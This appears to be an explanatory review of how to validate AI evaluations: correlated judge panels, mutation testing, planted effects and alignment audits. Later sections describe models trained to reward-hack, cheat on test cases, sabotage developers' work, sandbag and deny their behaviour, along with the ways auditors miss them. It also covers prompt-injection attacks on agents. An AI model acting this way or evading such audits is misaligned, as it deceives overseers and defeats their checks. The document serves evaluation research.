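Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

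In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that they showed only correlations and could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

### Panels of judges

Evaluators often use several models as judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. The correction for related prompts also applies to judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges count as only *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Adding judges cannot raise this effective number above 1/*ρ*.

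Several researchers have applied this formula to language models. Kohli's judges classified the logical relation between two sentences. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel checked labels for products in online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
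| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: judge configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, which is questionable for ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number of independent judges rose only to 2.7.

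Counting every vote as separate evidence can also change which system appears better. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. The difference between the two sets of responses is statistically significant if each vote is treated as independent (*z* = 2.03), but not if each pair is treated as one observation (*z* = 1.52).

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. *SynthAVE* found a larger gap, 0.53 compared with 0.34. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models, but a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones.

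A more independent panel isn't necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three frontier judges from different companies were right on 93.3%. The small models made different mistakes, but also many more. It is also unclear whether a panel beats a single judge. Kohli's best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, whereas the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members.

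These correlations between judges show how little a second or third judge adds. How much the first judge catches depends instead on the errors it shares with the system under test. Measuring those shared errors requires answers known to be wrong.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have repeatedly found that when a model compares its own answer with another model's, it picks its own too often. The usual explanation is that it recognises its own writing and prefers it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler explanation, that a model unable to answer a question also can't tell which answer is better.

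One study took questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two and measured the judge's probability of voting for it. The study then replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured the probability again. Across nine datasets and 16 models, the judge's votes for the other model's poor answer accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average. In 44% of the experiments, no self-preference remained or the judge slightly preferred the other model's poor answer to its own.

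Some self-preference remained. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers a 44% chance of winning, 23 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers from other models. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 38% chance, 5 points more than it gave comparable answers from other models.

A model judging its own answers may miss an error because it favours its own writing or because it can't tell which answer is right. In the first case, an equally capable outside judge will do better. In the second, the evaluator needs a judge that can answer the question. A model from the same family may be a poor replacement in both cases, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour related models.

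*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer. This keeps a model from appearing biased just because its answers are better. However, the measure cannot separate favouritism from a mistake the model makes both when answering and when judging, since a model that treats a false medical claim as true will also rank an answer containing it too highly.

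### What a correlated checker can still catch

A checker that shares half of a system's errors is still useful. If it misses 10% of the errors it doesn't share (*m* = 0.1), it catches 45% of all the system's errors. When 10% of the system's answers are wrong and the checker never rejects a correct one, discarding rejected answers lowers the error rate to 5.8%.

The overlap also depends on what the checker has to do. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking proposed factors only requires multiplying them, so a model that would fail to find the factors may still be good at checking them. Goel and colleagues accept that oversight by models is promising where checking an answer is easier than producing it, though they expect that shared stylistic preferences could still bias the scores.

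Changing the method can reduce the overlap too. To check a program that decides whether three points fit inside a circle, a tester could write a slower program that tries thousands of possible centres and measures the distance from each to the three points. This slower program never uses the circle through all three points, so it would expose the mistake that many coding agents made.

Running code or consulting a source provides evidence that does not depend on what the model believes. A program can crash even if its author and reviewer both expected it to work, and a search of the cited document can show that a quotation is missing. But running a program shows only what it returns, not whether the result is correct. If a model makes a geometry mistake in a program and repeats it when calculating the expected test results, the program will pass. A model can also find the right document and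 misread it.

### Independence of interest

People usually call an evaluator independent because it has no stake in the result. An outside laboratory that is paid the same whether a model passes or fails has this independence of interest, so it has less reason than the developer to overlook a bad result. But if the laboratory grades the answers with the developer's own model, it lacks independence of error, and the grader may accept the mistakes the laboratory was hired to find.

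A developer's engineers have a stake in the launch, but if they compare the model's answers with physical measurements, the model's errors can't affect the reference answers. The engineers may still choose easy questions or leave out an embarrassing result, which an outside laboratory would be less likely to do. Anyone reporting an outside evaluation therefore needs to say which model graded the answers and where the reference answers came from, as well as who paid for the work.

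## How do you measure whether a test can detect failure?

To measure a test's detection rate, we run it on systems we already know are faulty and count how many it flags. We also run it on systems we know are sound, because a test that flags everything would get a perfect score on the faulty ones. Scientists call the faulty systems positive controls and the sound ones negative controls. As in medicine, "positive" means that the test should report something.

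Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm is a weak positive control, because it shows only that the battery and horn work. Holding a smoking match under the alarm also tests the sensor. Neither test would reveal that the alarm is somewhere smoke doesn't reach, the most common reason for failure in the English figures.

A few controls are not enough to establish a high detection rate. A test that finds ten out of ten planted faults could still miss up to 26% of such faults, at the usual 95% confidence level, by the same calculation as for a clean run of trials. If it finds a hundred out of a hundred, the upper limit on its miss rate falls to 3%. A test that raises no false alarms on ten sound systems could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

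### Mutation testing

It is easy to plant faults in software. Suppose a program uses the condition `age >= 18` to decide who may open an account, and its tests try the ages 10 and 30. The program passes both. To find out what these tests can detect, a tester changes the condition to `age > 18`, so that the program wrongly turns away people who are exactly 18. The changed program still passes both tests, but it fails a third test that tries the age 18.

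Programmers call the altered program a mutant and the technique mutation testing. A tool makes many mutants by applying fixed rules, called mutation operators, such as replacing one comparison with another or deleting a statement. It then runs the tests on each mutant. The mutation score is the proportion of mutants that the tests catch. The original program is the negative control, although it may also contain bugs.

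| Altered condition | Tests at 10 and 30 | With a test at 18 | With tests at 18 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age < 18` | caught | caught | caught |
| `age == 18` | caught | caught | caught |
| `age > 18` | missed | caught | caught |
| `age >= 17` | missed | missed | caught |
| `age > 17` | missed | missed | missed |
| Mutation score | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |

If ages are whole numbers, no test can catch the last mutant, because "over 17" and "at least 18" mean the same thing. This is an equivalent mutant, which differs from the original in its text but not its behaviour. Leaving it out raises the final score from 4/5 to 4/4. If the program also accepted an age of 17.5, the mutant would be a real fault that the tests had missed.

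No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave identically, so testers can't remove all equivalent mutants automatically. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, leave them in the calculation on the grounds that they are rare in practice. The mutation score also depends on how mutants in code that the tests never run are counted. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one score is 26% if these mutants count as misses and 41% if they are left out. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

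Mutation testing is good at exposing tests that pass whether or not the code is correct. For example, if a test gets its expected answer by calling the function it is testing, that answer changes whenever the function does, so the test passes every mutant that still runs.

A more common measure of a set of tests is coverage, the proportion of the program's lines that the tests run. The tests at 10 and 30 run the whole condition and produce both answers, so they have full coverage but miss the fault at 18. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) found the same thing on a large scale. Meta used a language model to plant faults in its own software and write tests that catch them. About half of the new tests caught faults that every existing test had missed, yet added no line coverage.

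### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

Mutation testing uses simple faults, such as a wrong comparison sign, but many serious bugs are more complicated. It therefore relies on the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. A complex fault is coupled to a set of simple faults if any test that detects all the simple faults also detects the complex one.

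Andrews (2005) compared mutants with known faults in several programs and concluded that the two were similar. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, so a detection rate measured on them may be too low.

The best-known study is by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared the tests that had missed it with the same tests plus one that exposes it. If real bugs are coupled to mutants, the added test should also catch mutants that the earlier tests missed.

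Of the bugs, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant, and the other 95 were not. Just and colleagues thought that better mutation operators could produce mutants coupled to 32 of these 95. In one of those 32, a programmer had passed a function's arguments in the wrong order, and in another the program searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. For the remaining 63 bugs, nearly 18% of the total, they found no obvious operator that would help.

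Part of the 73% is due to coverage, since a test that reaches new code will catch mutants there even if it is a poor test. The additional test caught an average of 28 more mutants when it reached new code and two more when it didn't. Of the tests that reached no new code, 40% caught no additional mutants. Even after allowing for coverage, test suites that detected a real bug had significantly higher mutation scores than those that did not.

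Later results are mixed. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), a 2022 study of a larger collection of Java bugs again found high rates of coupling. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites work by Papadakis and colleagues in which mutation scores were only weakly correlated with the detection of real faults once they controlled for the number of tests. Larger test suites detect more mutants and more real bugs, so the two can correlate even if mutants and real bugs have little in common. These findings are compatible because a bug can be coupled to just two mutants out of thousands, and catching it then hardly changes the overall score.

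Many programmers now have language models write their tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.5 between the mutation score of such tests and the proportion of real bugs they detected, without accounting for the number of tests. A different way of combining the results gave a weaker correlation. The score was more useful for ranking the models that wrote the tests.

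Language models can also write the mutants. Wang and colleagues built a system called SMART, which shows a model similar bugs from other projects before asking it to insert a bug. In a charting program, for example, the model replaced a count of rows with a count of columns. For 93% of 1,991 real Java bugs, the tests that expose the bug also detected SMART's mutants, compared with 58% and 32% for two earlier systems.

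That standard is easy to meet, because a test can detect both a mutant and a bug that are not much alike. So Wang and colleagues also compared which tests fail on each. If four tests fail on the mutant, nine fail on the bug and three fail on both, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. The average similarity was 0.38 for SMART and 0.26 for the better of the earlier systems. SMART's mutants are therefore more realistic than those of the earlier systems, but they still behave quite differently from real bugs.

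*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) also gives the model the existing tests, and finds that this produces subtler mutants. It argues that a few of these are more useful than many trivial ones, because people have to review the results. This is a sensible way to improve a set of tests, but it makes the mutation score a poor estimate of the detection rate, since a model that has seen the tests can generate mutants that those tests are likely to miss.

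### Planting effects in AI evaluations

Evaluators of AI models often look for a statistical difference, such as a higher error rate on one kind of question. They can check their method by adding a difference of known size to simulated data and seeing how often the method finds it.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, did this for JANUS, a procedure for finding where a model's errors concentrate. JANUS compares the model's error rates on questions with and without each of many yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. With many properties, some will show a large difference by chance. JANUS therefore makes "decoys" by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions, so that any difference a decoy shows is accidental.

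Suppose there are 10 real properties and 200 decoys, and 6 of the real properties and 10 of the decoys exceed a threshold. One decoy in 20 has passed, so we expect about 0.5 of the 10 real properties to pass by chance. The estimated proportion of false findings is 0.5/6, or about 8%, within JANUS's limit of 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on questions held back for this purpose.

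The positive control was a set of 160 questions about linked tables. Half of the questions required three look-ups, and the rest required one. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the three-look-up questions wrong and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. JANUS then found no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

The simulations show why the successful control alone is not enough to conclude that the model's errors on those benchmarks have no pattern. In them, Repantis and colleagues planted smaller differences, using each audit's sample sizes. They also shuffled the errors at random, so that any pattern JANUS confirmed had to be false.

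| Sample sizes from | False pattern confirmed | 5-point difference found | 10-point difference found | 15-point difference found | Difference found about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table questions | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The difference in the positive control was 57.5 points, so large that the control is little evidence of whether JANUS can find differences of ordinary size. If the model made 10% more errors on long questions in LongBench v2, JANUS would almost certainly have missed it. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge this. The samples are small, with 115 questions from LongBench v2, and standard statistical methods found nothing on the public benchmarks either.

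Planted effects can also show how many runs an evaluation needs. Agent Security Bench (ASB) measures the attack success rate over 400 cases in which an agent has two legitimate tools and a third that belongs to an attacker. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found that the order in which ASB lists the tools depends on a random setting of the programming language. Changing that setting alone altered up to 17% of the verdicts on one agent, Llama-3.1-8B.

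Researchers ran an agent 12 times with randomly ordered tools and no defence, then split the runs at random into two groups of six. In one group, they changed some successful attacks to failures to simulate a defence that lowered the attack success rate by a known amount. They repeated the split 2,000 times. One analysis compared the two groups' averages, while another used McNemar's test, a standard method, to compare a single run from each.

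| Planted reduction | Found with six runs per group | Found with one run per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |

Most of this improvement probably comes from the additional runs, not the choice of test. The success rate in a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and a 3-point effect is only 1.6 times as large. Averaging six runs per group reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.75 points, so a 3-point effect is four times as large. Published evaluations often use single runs. The paper that introduced ASB reports 39 effects of defences, each based on one value, and half of them are smaller than 2.75 points.

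Bounite and Iklassov also propose a stricter test, meant to stay valid even if someone chose the random settings to get a good result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it detected none of the planted effects, even those as large as 10 points. Its failure to confirm a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence doesn't work.

### Systems that do nothing

Evaluators can also test a benchmark with a system that cannot have the property the benchmark is meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that sent only empty replies resolved more of τ-bench's airline customer service tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o. Such a control costs almost nothing to run, and its score is a baseline for interpreting all other scores.

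Bounite and Iklassov accidentally tested whether ASB could detect a failure. In four runs, a software incompatibility caused the server to reject all 400 requests. ASB reported an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible result, although no request had reached a model.

The same fault can distort a result that still looks plausible. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, a defence that puts markers around the user's task caused the server to reject between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases. ASB counted these as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% without the defence. But in the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

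An agent can also resist attacks by not acting at all. Another defence, which warns the agent about instructions hidden in its tools, lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's attack success rate by about 26 points. In 76 of the 110 attacks it stopped, the agent didn't use any tool. The defence still had some real effect, because the success rate also fell from 33% to 12% when the agent did use its tools. Bounite and Iklassov recommend recording failed runs as inconclusive and reporting how often the agent acts. They have also released a patch for ASB that fixes the tool-order problem.

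### Faults in the evaluation software

The rejected requests were easy to notice because a rate of exactly 0% looks suspicious. Other faults produce believable numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe several such faults that they found in their own software while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models. They edited the benchmark questions either by rewording them, which should leave the model's score unchanged, or by changing their meaning, which should usually alter it.

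On two benchmarks, one of the rewordings never reached the model. A program that displayed the questions showed the new wording, but the scoring program built its own copy of each question without it. The model would have seemed perfectly stable under this rewording because it was answering the same question twice.

On CrowS-Pairs, which contains pairs of sentences with and without a social stereotype, the software had stored the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. Mistral-7B scored 99%, which meant that it nearly always preferred the stereotype. This is Melchior's opposing method, and nobody noticed at first because the score looked like excellent fairness. On TruthfulQA, the software listed the correct options first, which would inflate the score of a model with a mild preference for the first option, and one early run scored 100%.

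Li and colleagues introduced another fault while repairing the first one. To decide whether a model considered a text toxic, the new scoring program looked up the probabilities of two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the program fell back on the more common answer. On those items it always gave the same answer, so rewording a question had a measured effect of exactly zero. The researchers found the fault only by inspecting the underlying probabilities.

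Dummy models with known behaviour would have exposed some of these faults. A model that always picks the stereotyped sentence should get the worst score on CrowS-Pairs, and one that always picks the first option should do no better than chance on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues recommend that every repair come with a test that fails on the old code, so that each fault becomes a positive control for later versions. Their evidence is a single case study, so it doesn't show how common such faults are elsewhere.

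### Validating a grader

A grader, whether a person, a model or a script, is also a test, so it too needs controls, which are answers that someone has already labelled as acceptable or faulty. Four of the ten results in Li and colleagues' audit depended on graders that nobody had properly validated. One of these graders identified refusals by searching for ten text patterns.

Once we know a grader's error rates, we can correct its results. Suppose it flags a fraction *s* of faulty answers and a fraction *f* of sound ones. If a fraction *p* of all answers is faulty, it will flag *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of them. Rearranging gives

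*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Test A had a detection rate (*s*) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (*f*) of 10%, and it flagged 17 of the hundred systems. The formula gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10%, which is the true figure. If we had wrongly put the false-alarm rate at 12%, the result would have been 7.4%. Errors like this distort the result more as *s* and *f* get closer together. When the two are equal, the correction is impossible because the grader's flags carry no information.

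The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on new answers as on the labelled ones. A more capable model may make subtler mistakes, which the grader misses more often.

Measuring only the detection rate can be misleading. In *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) paired each prompt with an acceptable response and one that violates a standard of safety, values or cultural sensitivity. Models specialised in one of these areas reached a "coverage" of up to 97.6%, but had a "false failure rate" above 50% when all three standards applied. If these terms mean the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, such a model is less than twice as likely to flag a violation as to flag an acceptable response (a likelihood ratio below 2).

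The labels may be wrong. Naseem and colleagues used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to filter the responses, so a grader that shares Llama's errors would appear more accurate than it is.

### Faults that nobody planted

The main objection to all these methods is that a control shows only that a test can find the kind of fault somebody planted. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing the faults they encountered instead of planting some, since planting "presupposes you already know which faults to inject". JANUS has the same limitation, because it cannot report a pattern in a property missing from its list.

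Planting more varied faults gives a better measure of what a test can detect. *EduPluginBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking teaching software written by AI, holds back some of its mutation operators (the rules for planting faults) to check whether its conclusions depend on the kinds of fault planted. If a test does well on familiar faults and badly on the ones held back, its designers have probably fitted it to the familiar ones. The benchmark also counts a planted fault only after a separate check confirms that the change had the intended effect. Otherwise, a change that did nothing would look like a fault the test had missed.

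A good result on the held-back faults is encouraging, but somebody had to think of those faults too. Real bugs avoid this problem, but a collection of them leaves out the bugs nobody has noticed, which are the ones a new test would be most useful for finding. Just and colleagues, for example, started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and kept 357, discarding those that did not compile, that no test could reproduce, or that they could not separate from other changes. Every bug they kept was therefore one that a developer had noticed and for which a test existed.

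The difficulty is greater for AI models than for Java programs, because there are few catalogues of their past faults. Some researchers instead train models to have hidden behaviours and ask auditors to find them, which gives a detection rate for only those behaviours. Any detection rate is more informative if the evaluator lists the kinds of fault planted and gives the rate for each. A reader worried about another kind can then see that it wasn't tested.

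## Do audits of AI models find the failures planted in them?

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour in an AI model by someone who doesn't know what that behaviour is, or whether there is any. The auditor has to think of what might be wrong before testing for it, whereas a benchmark of harmful requests tests for a kind of failure its makers chose in advance.

Researchers measure how often auditors miss things by training a model to have a particular behaviour and giving it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The model is a positive control, like a mutant in software testing. Scoring is harder than with mutants because someone has to decide whether the auditor's description matches the trained behaviour.

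Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first large exercise of this kind in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the designers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. The exercise covered only one objective, and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer.

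### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor so they could repeat the same audits many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies, but others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

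The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on conversations in which the assistant displays the behaviour and others on documents that describe the model as having it. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger version of this training. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

In each run, the auditing agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then submitted up to ten guesses, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. The simplest set allowed only conversation, and each of the other 12 added one tool.

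| What the agent could use | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and text completion, with varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Conversation and user sampling, with varied inputs | 53.2% |
| Conversation and prefilling, with varied inputs | 51.6% |
| Conversation and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text, such as the opening of a memo, outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling forces the model's reply to begin with chosen words. All three methods helped when another model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, but none helped when the agent had to write the inputs itself, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%.

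The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training. With text completion on varied inputs, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

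### Petri as an auditing tool

Petri is an automated auditor that starts from short written instructions called seeds. It turns each seed into a conversation with the model, and a judge then scores the transcript for concerning or bizarre behaviour. In AuditBench, the agent could read summaries of each model's 50 highest-scoring Petri transcripts, out of about 318.

These summaries helped the agent find some behaviours but made it worse at finding others. With them, it found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a bias towards animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Petri's standard seeds mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, so they were a poor match for many of the 14 behaviours. The 30.9% therefore applies to those seeds, and an auditor who wrote others might do better.

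Petri's results do seem to depend on how a model behaves, at least for failures that researchers have already named. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training that reduced ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Petri found less of the targeted behaviour after training in almost every comparison, and its scores improved as the models' benchmark scores did. But these researchers knew which failure they were looking for, and an auditor usually doesn't.

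### From evidence to a finding

A tool can produce good evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest three explanations.

Auditing agents often don't use their tools. In two-thirds of runs where the agent had to write its own inputs for the text completion tool, it never called the tool. A tool can also distract the agent. Honesty steering changes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, but the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which the agent then investigated. In runs that used Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with conversation alone.

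The remaining explanation is that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. One planted behaviour was to write code that returns the expected answers to known test cases instead of solving the problem. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity gave the agent a strong clue by pointing to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model's planted behaviour was to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but the agent reported sycophancy instead.

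The same tool did help with the model that opposes AI regulation. Among the easiest models, conversation alone revealed this behaviour in one of 16 runs, and adding the tool raised that to eight. The agent saw features related to regulation and criticism of governments, then questioned the model about AI policy until it showed the bias.

Anthropic got a similar result when it tested a lighter version of its own pre-release audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage from auditors, and mixed them with two benign models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

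Petri's overall report and average scores had identified only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage, but this evidence was easy to miss among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Guessing by coin toss would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time, so the result is probably not luck. But the sample is small, so finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and raising no false alarm on the two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

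### What a success rate means

AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of ten guesses is right. The agent's instructions state that the model has a planted behaviour and encourage the agent to submit close to the maximum number of guesses. If it submits ten per run and at most one matches the planted behaviour, only about 6% of its guesses match, even with the best tool. The others may be mistakes or may describe real quirks that Llama already had. Someone auditing a real model would have to investigate all ten.

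With ten guesses, an agent could also score well without questioning the model. Flattery, self-promotion, deferring to users, encouraging emotional attachment and cheating on test cases are familiar complaints about chatbots, and all five are among the 14 behaviours. If the judge accepted the descriptions, a fixed list covering these five would succeed on 5 out of 14, or 36%, which is as good as conversation alone. The agent evidently did more than this, since it found the animal welfare bias in 60 of 64 runs and improved greatly with better tools. But a success rate of 35.5% is hard to interpret without the score of an agent that never sees the model, just as τ-bench needed the score of an agent that does nothing.

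The judge can make mistakes too. If it accepted every correct list of guesses and 5% of the incorrect ones, the usual correction for such errors would lower the 35.5% to 32.1% and the 58.0% to 55.8%. Errors of this size would not change the ranking of the tools if the judge were equally lenient with all of them. Claude models also generated most of the training data, carried out the audits and judged the guesses, so the agent may have found these behaviours easier to recognise and describe than behaviours devised by another source.

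The number of runs can also make the results look more precise than they are. If the 896 runs with conversation alone were independent, the standard error of the 35.5% would be 1.6 percentage points. But they cover only 14 behaviours, and the agent found some of these nearly every time and others rarely. If the success rates for individual behaviours have a standard deviation of 30 points (an assumed figure), the standard error for a new set of similar behaviours is 30/√14, or about 8 points. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, because every tool was tested on the same models.

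### False alarms

All of AuditBench's success rates come from models with a planted behaviour, so they don't measure false alarms. An agent told to find a planted behaviour would probably also submit several guesses about an unmodified model. If it always did, the fact that it reported something would have a likelihood ratio of 1. AuditBench measures how well an agent identifies a fault it knows is there, which is easier than deciding whether a model is faulty.

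Two other studies report both error rates, though for narrower tasks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent had to distinguish harmful from benign fine-tuning of a model. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent 90 minutes on a record of AI research and then estimated the probability that it contained sabotage.

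| Task and conditions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, all tools | 56.2% | 1% | 56 | 0.44 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, questioning the models only | 1.4% | 1% | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Research sabotage, flagged at 54% confidence | 51% | 31% | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Research sabotage, flagged at 30% confidence | 82% | 73% | 1.1 | 0.67 |

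The first and third rows have similar detection rates, but a flag in the first is about 34 times stronger as evidence. If 1% of research records contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of flagged records would contain it, so an investigator would have to review about 60 flagged records to find one with sabotage. None of the four passes is strong evidence of soundness, and a pass from an agent that could only question the models is almost no evidence at all.

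The best set of tools can also depend on how many false alarms are acceptable. For harmful fine-tuning, the full set had the highest detection rate when the researchers allowed 1% false alarms. When they allowed none, the full set found only 6.2% of cases, while a smaller set found 45.3%. Auditors who rely on a benchmark that records only detections could therefore choose the wrong set.

The poorest result comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign decoys, and gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that had no effect on their test scores. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified one sandbagger, missed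 the other, and wrongly flagged all three benign models.

In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and training on a single worked example brought out the sandbaggers' full ability. But this training sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. The benign decoys were designed to look suspicious, so ordinary models would presumably cause fewer false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models. The 2025 game by Marks and colleagues had no benign decoys, so its three successes out of four are hard to compare with this result.

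### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Researchers disagree about whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues think the ones they planted may be easier. They cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, whereas a behaviour that emerges gradually may be more spread out. The success of text completion on the models trained on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour also suggests that planted behaviours may be easier to find. Those models could reproduce material from the documents when they continued a fragment of text, but a model whose failure arose in ordinary training may not have been trained on any description of it.

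Taylor and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. Their colleagues trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt to the auditors' attempts to expose it. Treutlein and colleagues raise a similar uncertainty about their saboteurs. Some stated their intentions when the auditor forced the opening words of a reply, but this may have worked only because of how the researchers trained them. The researchers also did not train them to evade an audit, and a real saboteur might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

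Neither side has shown which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies by failure. AuditBench's own results are a good reason not to apply its rates to natural failures. Every group had the same 14 behaviours, yet average success more than halved between the easiest group and the hardest. If the method of planting matters that much, 58% is not even a rough estimate of the success rate for a behaviour that nobody planted.

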